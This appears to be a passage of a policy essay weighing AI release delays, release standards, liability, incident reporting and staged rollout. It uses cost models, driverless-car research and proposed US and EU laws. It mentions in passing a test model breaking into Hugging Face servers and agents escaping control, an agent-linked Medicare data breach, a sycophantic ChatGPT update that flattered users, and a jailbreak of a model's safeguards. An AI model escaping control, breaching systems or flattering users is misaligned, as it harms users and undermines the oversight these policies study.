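The Firefox evidence applies best to faults that are common, visible and minor. A browser crash usually wastes a minute of the user's time, and Mozilla receives an automatic report. An AI agent that sends private data to a stranger may not produce any report, and a patch the next day can't bring the data back. For accidents like these, finding a fault before release is much more useful than fixing it quickly afterwards.

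### Driverless cars that are only slightly safer

While a car maker waits until its driverless car is nearly perfect, people keep driving themselves, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimates how many more people could die because of this wait.

"The Enemy of Good", a 2017 RAND report, compares releasing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It simulates many possible futures, varying how quickly the cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much road experience helps. Releasing at 10% saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all the futures. Over about 30 years it saved more lives in all of them, and in many the difference exceeded half a million.

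Delaying driverless cars that are already safer than human drivers can lead to more deaths. In a hypothetical example, driverless cars do a tenth of all driving, in which human drivers would kill 4,000 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 of those lives a year, so 2,000 more people would die during a five-year wait for cars that are 75% safer. Releasing early also gives the developer more road experience, which may speed up the improvement.

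Early release could still be worse if it damaged public trust. In the same example, cars that are 75% safer save 3,000 lives a year. If crashes by the early cars led the public or politicians to reject the technology, delaying the better cars by even one year, more people would die than the early release had saved. The RAND result therefore depends on people continuing to accept cars that are safer on average but still kill some of their passengers.

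Crash data now exist for at least one company. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless cars with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. There were few such crashes, and Waymo has an interest in the result, but the difference is large.

If that figure also held for deaths, Waymo would already have passed RAND's 75% threshold, but 56.7 million miles is too few to establish this yet. The United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, so human drivers would average less than one death over that distance. By the rule of three, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than that average.

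Waymo's record also doesn't test the early release that RAND recommended. Google began the project in 2009, and the public could not ride without a human driver at the wheel until 2020, at first only in the Phoenix area. Waymo then expanded gradually to other cities. The data come from a cautious release after long development, so they don't show how many people a hurried release would have killed or saved.

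RAND's argument carries over best when an AI system replaces something more dangerous. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes than the tired doctor it assists could save lives from the first day. Every mile in a driverless car roughly replaces a mile of human driving, but people also use AI agents for work that nobody did before. Accidents in that work add to the total, so a delay prevents them for as long as it lasts. RAND also had a well-measured death rate for human driving to start from, and most uses of AI have no such baseline.

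### When a delay pays

A delay is worthwhile if the cost of the accidents it permanently prevents exceeds the benefits people lose while they wait. Suppose a rule delays a system's release by *D* days, and a successor will replace the system *T* days after the system is completed. Without the rule, the system causes *a* accidents a day, at an average cost of *c* each. Repairs during the wait permanently prevent a share *f* of those accidents. Each day of use brings a net benefit of *B* compared with whatever people would use instead, after subtracting the cost of each option's accidents.

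The delay then pays if

*f* × *a* × *c* × (*T* − *D*) > *B* × *D*.

The left side is the value of the accidents that the repairs prevent over the remaining days of service. The right side is the benefit lost during the wait. If the new system's only benefit is lower accident costs, the formula gives the 2.2% break-even from the earlier comparison of 30 and 45 days.

Suppose the invented system that people use half a million times a day, and that causes one accident a day, has a broader benefit, with each use worth $1 more than the alternative. Each accident costs $100,000 on average, and the system's successor arrives in 730 days. A 30-day delay then costs users $15 million. If repairs remove a fifth of the accidents, they save $14 million over the remaining 700 days, so the delay costs $1 million more than the repairs save.

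| Length of delay | Benefit forgone at $1 a use | Accidents that repairs must remove at $1 a use | Accidents that repairs must remove at 10 cents a use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | $10.5 million | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| 30 days | $15 million | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 45 days | $22.5 million | 32.8% | 3.3% |
| 90 days | $45 million | 70.3% | 7.0% |

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends heavily on the value of each use, which outsiders know least about. If the previous model does almost the same job, users lose perhaps 10 cents per use by waiting, and even modest repairs justify the delay. If the new model can do something valuable that the old one can't, a 90-day wait is worthwhile only if it prevents most of the accidents.

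If the successor is delayed too, users mostly receive the same benefits a month late, and the delay does much less harm. That may be a fair description of an office assistant, but a patient who needs the drug this month can still be harmed by the wait.

Rare disasters can reverse the result. If one accident in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the others still average $100,000, the average cost rises to about $1.1 million. At $1 a use, a 30-day delay would need to prevent only about 2% of accidents to break even, instead of 21%. But this assumes that repairs prevent the rare accidents as often as the common ones, and ordinary testing finds the common ones first. A delay that prevented a fifth of the small accidents and none of the disasters would save $14 million and cost $15 million.

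## Release standards, power to block, and liability

A release standard ties release to test results instead of a fixed number of days. Suppose one model is safe and passes in 12 days, while another has a dangerous fault that takes 80 days to fix. Under a 45-day delay, both developers could release on day 45, which is 33 days late for the safe model and 35 days early for the faulty one. If people would use the safe model 500,000 times a day and each use is worth $1 more than the alternative, the 33 lost days cost them $16.5 million.

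A release standard avoids both mistakes only if the tests measure the danger correctly. Qi ranked a minimum quality standard first, but did so using a mathematical model in which no testing was needed.

### From defining the hazard to hearing appeals

To apply a release standard, a regulator has to define the hazard, set a threshold, test the model, decide whether the developer may release it, and hear appeals.

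American proposals mostly define the hazard as a catastrophe. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The hypothetical model from earlier sections causes one accident a day at an average cost of $100,000, so it would take more than 27 years to do $1 billion of damage, and no single accident would come near the threshold. A standard based on this definition might prevent a disaster but would not cover most everyday accidents.

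The threshold is harder to set. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The hypothetical model brings benefits of about $183 million a year at $1 a use, so officials who simply compared expected values could accept an 18% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster. They could read the test more strictly, but the bill sets no numerical limit. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this calculation to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release risky models.

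Suppose instead that a regulator requires 95% confidence that a model fails less than twice per million conversations. By the rule of three, the model must complete 1.5 million conversations without a failure, which takes 30 days at 50,000 a day. A model that fails once per million, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Testers could pass such a model about three times out of four, with the same confidence, by allowing up to ten failures in 8.5 million conversations. That would take 170 days, longer than any delay proposed in Washington.

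Retesting causes the opposite problem. A model that fails exactly twice per million has a 5% chance of passing the 30-day test by luck. If the developer may take the test 14 times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about half. The regulator would have to count the failed attempts or require a larger test after each failure.

For some dangers, no valid test exists. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of their successors). Even tests for cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods. If a law forbids release until a model passes a test that doesn't exist, the delay is open-ended and lasts until somebody invents the test or lawmakers change the rule, whether or not the model is safe.

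Lawmakers can avoid this with a deadline, but then an untested model may be released. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without doing so. A model would therefore be most likely to avoid the standard when the NSA was busiest or when the model was hardest to assess.

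Someone must also decide whether a system can be released. Private evaluators may have more experts than the government, but they have a reason to please the companies that hire them. A rule against paying for a favourable result doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm next time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could evaluate the systems itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff would still need access to the models and expertise that they now largely lack.

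Finally, appeals need to be quick, because a model may be obsolete within months. They also need to give judges something they can examine, such as whether officials followed a published test, which is much easier for a judge to check than whether a new model is dangerous.

### Who could stop a release

Congress has not passed any of the American proposals below. They differ most in whether a model needs approval before release and in who can block the release.

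| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Is approval needed before release? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposed in June | No, but the government must evaluate it | Not the government evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Before the House since July | No | The commerce secretary |
| Senate draft | Talks stalled in September | Not settled | The government, subject to a court challenge |
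| Anthropic's draft bill | Reported in October | No | A federal judge |
| American AI Security Act | Before the House since November | Generally yes, unless the review is late | The NSA, through its recommendations |

OpenAI's proposal would make evaluation mandatory without creating a release standard, since the government evaluator couldn't block a model. Publishing a bad result might still put off customers or help injured people sue. The proposal also includes annual audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that these would check whether a company followed its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

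Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework. The Institute for Security and Technology compares it with aviation regulation because the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. The draft bill that Anthropic later took to Congress seems narrower. According to CNA, it covers only dangers that are foreseeable and imminent, exceed the same limits of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to suspend the model.

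A model could fail a test without posing an imminent danger, so the draft bill might allow the release of models that the June framework would have blocked. Anthropic says the bill represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act before involving a court. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, then a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on new findings. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on the provisional order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If the developer applied on the first day and the secretary took the full 30, the provisional order would lapse by day 37 unless a final order replaced it. Otherwise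 it could last 45 days. The wait in Warner's September bill is equally long, but the provisional order would apply only to one model that officials had reason to consider dangerous.

The secretary could also stop training and internal use, which a release delay doesn't restrict. In principle, this power would cover the unreleased research model that broke into Hugging Face. But the secretary would have had to know about the danger and expect catastrophic harm. The breach reached 41 servers and caused no deaths, so it probably wouldn't have met that standard.

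Under the bill, evaluators would examine the largest developers at least every six months, and the government could order extra assessments after an incident or a major change to a model. Without an extra assessment, a developer could release a model and replace it between two reports. However, evaluators would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier positive finding no longer holds.

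Trahan is rewriting the bill, and her 19 November revisions would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If officials could do this without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent, the result would be closer to a release standard. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

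Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the government block certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, according to Stan (2026) in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The talks had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, but Crowell & Moring (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican is president, according to its *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*.

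Pramila Jayapal, a House Democrat, has proposed a much stricter framework, the National AI Charter Act. Developers would have to test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Isolation could also prevent some accidents like those that happened during testing this year, if the facilities were better sealed than the developers' own.

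### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's limit. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce what the act calls systemic risks. They don't need the European Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can later make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

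A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who sign it promise to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. This works like a release standard, except that the developer sets the limit and normally decides whether the model meets it. The Commission can challenge a poor decision, but by then people may already be using the model.

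The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are closer to a true release standard. Suppliers must show that a system meets set requirements before selling it, although for many uses they can do the assessment themselves. These rules also cover everyday harms, such as wrongly rejecting good applicants, much better than a threshold of 50 casualties does.

But the technical standards that suppliers were supposed to follow came late. Partly for this reason, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and EU lawmakers agreed. The missing standards delayed the law rather than the products. A legislature that writes a release standard before the tests exist may also have to choose which to delay, with businesses pressing it to let products through.

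### Standards that developers set for themselves

OpenAI applied its own release standard when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Under a fixed 45-day delay with no other conditions, the company could have released the model on day 46 despite those results.

Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids some of the difficulty of choosing a threshold. Testers can give both models the same tasks and see which misbehaves more, without knowing what accident rate the public should accept. But if the previous model was dangerous, a slightly better one may be dangerous too. The comparison is also of little use for tasks that only the new model can do.

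OpenAI could have ignored the result, because no law required it to apply the test. A public pledge makes a bad result harder to ignore, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The company could still choose to hold back a model, but it no longer had a commitment that outsiders could enforce. A legal standard could restore that commitment for every developer it covered, though foreign competitors might still be exempt.

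### Making developers pay for accidents

Liability can give a developer a reason to wait even if no one sets a required number of days. In the earlier example, 30 days of repairs would prevent $14 million of accidents over the model's lifetime. If the developer earns 20 cents a use, waiting costs it $3 million, so it would choose to wait if it had to pay for every accident. If the model were safe enough that repairs would prevent only $700,000 of accidents, the developer would release it at once.

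The incentive to wait weakens when victims can't prove their cases. If they win compensation for only one accident in five, the repairs save the developer $2.8 million, less than the $3 million it would lose by waiting. The developer would then release the model early, even though the repairs would have prevented accidents costing $14 million in total.

Proof is difficult because several parties may share responsibility. When an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the fault may lie with the model's developer, the firm that built the product, or the employee who gave the instructions. The victim may not have the logs needed to find out who was at fault. In the Medicare case, Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI nearly three months after it happened.

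The EU has tried to make such cases easier. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals, so a company that loses money because an agent deleted its files would usually need a different legal basis for its claim.

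The largest accidents cause a different problem, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company with $10 billion faces a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $10 million. If it could remove the danger for $50 million, the public would gain far more than that, but the company would save money by doing nothing. Governments could require insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. Insurers would have a reason to inspect models, but they would need accident data that hardly anyone has.

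The Senate draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. OpenAI's proposal supports liability for severe harm with no blanket safe harbour, so following the rules would not automatically protect a company from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI states this only as a single principle and does not explain how courts would apply it.

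The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes one reason for evaluators to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat that evaluators could lose their licences if models they approved turned out to be unsafe.

### Learning from incident reports

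An accident report can prevent another accident if people act on it. If OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic might have found the three break-ins in its own tests later or not at all.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they had good reason to believe it had happened. They would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the Act would have required a report 27 days earlier, but to the Commerce Department rather than Services Australia. The Act would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach.

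A law's definition of an incident can leave out the accidents that prompted the law. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down the most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

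Reports also need to reach people who can use them. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual summary for Congress and the president, starting by January 2028, that combines incidents and removes names. This may help lawmakers see trends, but a developer needs to know within days how another company's agents escaped. Officials would need to send faster warnings, with enough detail to be useful but not enough for attackers to copy the method.

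Some of these duties already exist in state law. California's SB 53 requires incident reports and published safety frameworks, New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in these areas. In a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that if Congress overrides state laws before federal tests and evaluators are ready, there may be a period when neither set of rules works. Trahan's revised version would keep state laws that offer more protection.

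### Free speech and government power

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking speech before publication. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, so a developer could argue that the government needs an exceptionally strong reason to block a model's release. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

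The free-speech argument is stronger against a review of what a model says than against a review of whether it can hack into a power station. China's filing rules, which focus on public opinion, would be very hard to defend under the US constitution. A government that blocks a model for its hacking ability can argue that it is regulating what the model does, regardless of the opinions it expresses.

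The procedure for blocking a release can also affect whether a law is constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship law because it lacked safeguards such as a prompt decision by a court. Anthropic's draft bill would put a judge at the start of the process, as Cruz might prefer. The FRONTIER Act looks more open to challenge because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Its supporters could answer that a court may be too slow when a dangerous model is already running.

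Officials might also use the power for political reasons or to favour certain companies. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models over a concern that the department did not disclose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to inform Congress within three days, describe the danger and say what would end the order. The secretary would also have to publish final orders, with some redactions, but not provisional ones. No other official could block a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a department could bypass these safeguards by citing another reason, such as export controls.

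Blocking a safe model by mistake is also expensive. A 45-day order would cost the hypothetical model's users $22.5 million. If the order could prevent a $1 billion disaster, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 2.25%. Officials might struggle to show that such an unlikely disaster was "imminent", so the legal threshold could prevent some worthwhile orders. A lower threshold would let officials act sooner, but they would also block many more models that would never have caused a disaster.

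## Staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A developer can also stage a release, giving the system to a small group first and letting more people in as evidence arrives. Some faults then appear while few people are exposed to them, and the developer learns from real use sooner than it would under a release delay. The benefit depends on someone noticing the faults and on the developer being able to fix or withdraw the system.

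A typical staged release has four steps.

1. The developer chooses a first group, such as 1% of users picked at random or a list of trusted partners.
2. Staff watch for failures through complaints, automatic monitoring and samples of conversations.
3. If they notice nothing serious by a set date, they give more people access.
4. If they do notice something serious, they repair the system or withdraw it and return users to the previous version.

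### What a small first group prevents

Suppose a system fails twice per million uses. At full release it would have 100 million uses a day, so it would fail 200 times a day. People notice one failure in ten. The developer then needs three days to fix the fault, while the system stays in use.

On average, the first failure that anybody notices is the tenth to happen. This average depends only on the share of failures that people notice, so it is the same for a group of any size. But a small group takes longer to reach ten failures, and it has far fewer failures during the repair.

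| First group | Time until a failure is noticed | Failures by then | Failures during the repair | Uses forgone before full release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of use | 5 days | 10 | 6 | 792 million |
| 10% of use | 12 hours | 10 | 60 | 315 million |
| Everyone | 72 minutes | 10 | 600 | None |

A 30-day delay forgoes 3 billion uses, nearly four times as many as the 1% stage does, and may not reveal the fault. The testers in the earlier example hold 1.5 million conversations in 30 days, which would produce about three failures. If they too notice only one failure in ten, they have a 26% chance of noticing at least one. If they miss the fault, the developer releases the system to everyone on day 30 and about 610 failures follow. Testers looking for trouble would probably notice a larger share of failures than ordinary users do, but the 1% group holds as many conversations in a day and a half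 as the testers do in a month.

The table assumes that the developer keeps the group small until it has fixed the fault. But nobody knows in advance whether there is a fault, so the developer has to decide how long to wait for failures to appear. The rule of three still works if *n* counts only a tenth of the uses. At 1% of full use, the developer needs 15 days without a noticed failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below two per million. Those 15 days forgo about 1.5 billion uses, half as many as the 30-day delay does. At 10% of full use, the developer needs only a day and a half.

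A first group can therefore be too small. Suppose each failure costs $100,000 and each use is worth 10 cents more than the alternative. Compared with releasing to everyone at once, the 1% stage prevents $59 million of failures but costs users $79 million in lost benefits. The 10% stage prevents $54 million of failures and costs users about $32 million. If each use is worth $1 more, releasing to everyone at once is cheaper than either stage.

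Better monitoring reduces both failures and forgone uses. If people noticed half the failures instead of a tenth, they would catch one in the 1% group after two had occurred, which would take one day instead of five. Total failures would fall from 16 to 8, and the uses forgone would also halve.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages based on model size instead of audience. Anyone could download the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and over about nine months OpenAI published larger ones, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the stages gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger.

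Before releasing the largest version, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The score rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. Another partner showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

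That finding is fairly weak, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined groups could build similar models themselves. It also couldn't have recalled a version that turned out to be harmful. The staged release meant that people could at first misuse only the less capable versions, and the company's findings provide little evidence about accidents.

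### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), even supported their delusions and destructive ideas.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was in use for roughly five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the withdrawal.

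OpenAI had already released the update to a few users as a first stage and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The first group seemed to like it. But the test relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and people can approve of a model because it flatters them. Running the same test for another month would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

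Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery before launch, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test scores and happy users. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision. A short delay could have helped if staff had used it to turn the testers' unease into a test for flattery.

The fault seems to have come from several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users rated highly. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards, it concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch, which is a problem for any release delay that exempts small updates. It also promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, and to let volunteers try some models first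 and give feedback.

### Fable 5 and Astra

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and selected partners got Mythos 5, with fewer. Three days later, the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could write the same demonstration. The company objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier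 releases.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. During the suspension, it trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

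The suspension lasted almost as long as the 21-day wait in Senator Warner's July bill, but it was more disruptive because people had already begun to rely on the model. A longer wait before launch might not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic says its staff, the US and UK governments and private groups had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards in the weeks before launch. With three more weeks, they might have found the bypass, but they might also have considered it too minor to delay the launch.

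A more selective withdrawal would have disrupted users less, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Similar controls could help a developer withdraw a system from one country or type of customer while others kept using it, though users would have to give up some privacy.

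OpenAI staged the September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra by capability as well as by customer, restricting the model's strongest cyber features and giving businesses access first. Like Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview, the cyber restrictions mainly reduce misuse rather than accidents, since an agent doesn't need hacking features to delete the wrong files.

Fable 5's withdrawal provides no evidence about accident rates, because the government acted on a demonstration of possible misuse and neither side has described any resulting harm.

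### Learning from use or from waiting

Economists have used mathematical models to study how quickly people should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers a planner who decides how widely people use AI in each of two periods. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability *μ*. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b*, but if AI is harmful, it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*.

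In Gans's model, people discover the harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of full use the planner allows. Full use is certain to reveal the harm, and no use reveals nothing. If the planner can withdraw AI after discovering harm, full use in the first period has an expected value of

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. The first part, *b* − *μd*, is the expected result of the first period. The rest is the benefit of continuing if AI has proved safe. The total can be positive even when the planner expects a loss in the first period, because the loss pays for information.

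The table shows how much use the planner should allow in the first period when *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and *δ* is 0.9. The figures come from Gans's payoff equations because the formulas printed in the January 2024 draft contain some algebra mistakes.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals harm and AI can be withdrawn | If use reveals harm but AI cannot be withdrawn |
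|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full use | Full use | 69% of full use |
| 28% | None | Full use | 42% of full use |
| 35% | None | Full use | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

Learning from use favours faster release when the planner can withdraw AI. If withdrawal is impossible, people who adopted AI in the first period continue to suffer any harm from it in the second, so a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should start with partial use. A slightly pessimistic planner may also want partial use, because it is the only way to learn whether AI is beneficial.

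*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) recommends a much slower approach. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse, after which some industries can't return to the old technology. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more industries should adopt the new technology.

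Their example assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will happen at some point. If one does happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times what an industry produces. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage, while the long-term benefits are so large that a few years' delay reduces them relatively little.

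The two models differ mainly in how people learn about harm. Gans assumes that people discover it by using the technology, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they discover it as time passes, however few people use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Both models favour more caution when harm is irreversible, but in Gans's model people learn nothing by waiting without using the technology.

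Gans's equations can also be used to calculate how good testing must be to justify a delay. In the case with a 28% chance of harm, suppose testers can look for the harm during the first period while nobody else uses AI. If the planner could withdraw AI later, waiting is better than full release only if the testers would find a real harm at least 84% of the time. If withdrawal is impossible, waiting is better than any partial release once they would find it about 18% of the time. The chance of harm and the value of each use are invented, but the gap between 84% and 18% illustrates how much the case for a delay depends on whether the release can be undone.

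Gans's assumption fits some faults better than others. The GPT-4o update supports it, because the problem became clear only when the public used the update. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so people learned about that danger without a public release. Gans thinks learning in the lab works well for products that behave much the same in use, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first and later help them learn in new ways.

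Acemoglu and Lensman give little support to a fixed wait of a few weeks. With their numbers, 45 days without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to 19.9%. They argue for gradual adoption over decades, and one of their proposals resembles staged release. A regulator would let industries with low potential damage use the technology freely and make the others wait until it seemed safer. They also accept that people may learn from early use, which could justify trials in a few industries.

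### A limit on how fast use can grow

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider both what is learned from using a technology and what is learned as time passes. They propose a cap on how widely a company may deploy a technology. The regulator would adjust the cap as evidence arrives, and the company could deploy more slowly without a penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success, and may know more than the regulator. Such a company would normally prefer to move quickly, so if it stays below the cap, it is probably worried about something that also matters to the public. If it isn't worried, the cap stops it from moving too fast. They prove that the cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how its interests differ from the public's.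 Under somewhat narrower conditions, the cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to replace later.

A 30-day release delay is a crude version of such a limit. It allows no outside use for 30 days and unlimited use afterwards, whatever anyone has learned by then. A staged release could be adjusted in response to evidence, but regulators would need to know what the company's monitoring had found. Incident reports could supply some of this information.

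The proof assumes that use can never decrease, which suits an open-weight model better than one hosted on a company's servers. The paper also does not specify how high the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments. Both papers support limiting how much people use a technology before they understand it, but neither estimates how many AI accidents this would prevent.

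### Faults that staging handles badly

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Its developer could first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. A mandatory wait is easier to justify before publishing the weights than before the hosted release, because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model.

Staged release makes a disaster less likely, but even the first failure could be one. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is a disaster. The 610 failures under immediate full release would have a 46% chance of including at least one disaster, compared with 1.6% for the 16 failures in the 1% stage. If a harm would be intolerable even once, testers need to look for it before anyone outside the company uses the system.

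Monitoring may miss slow harms. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. Suppose the developer in the example took that long to discover each failure it eventually noticed, and moved from 1% to full use after 15 days without discovering any. The first noticed failure would happen around day 5 and be discovered around day 59. By then, the system would have caused about 8,800 failures at full use. A longer first stage would help, but some harms take years to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that adopt ChatGPT and may be unable to give it up even after it becomes clear that it harms students' learning.

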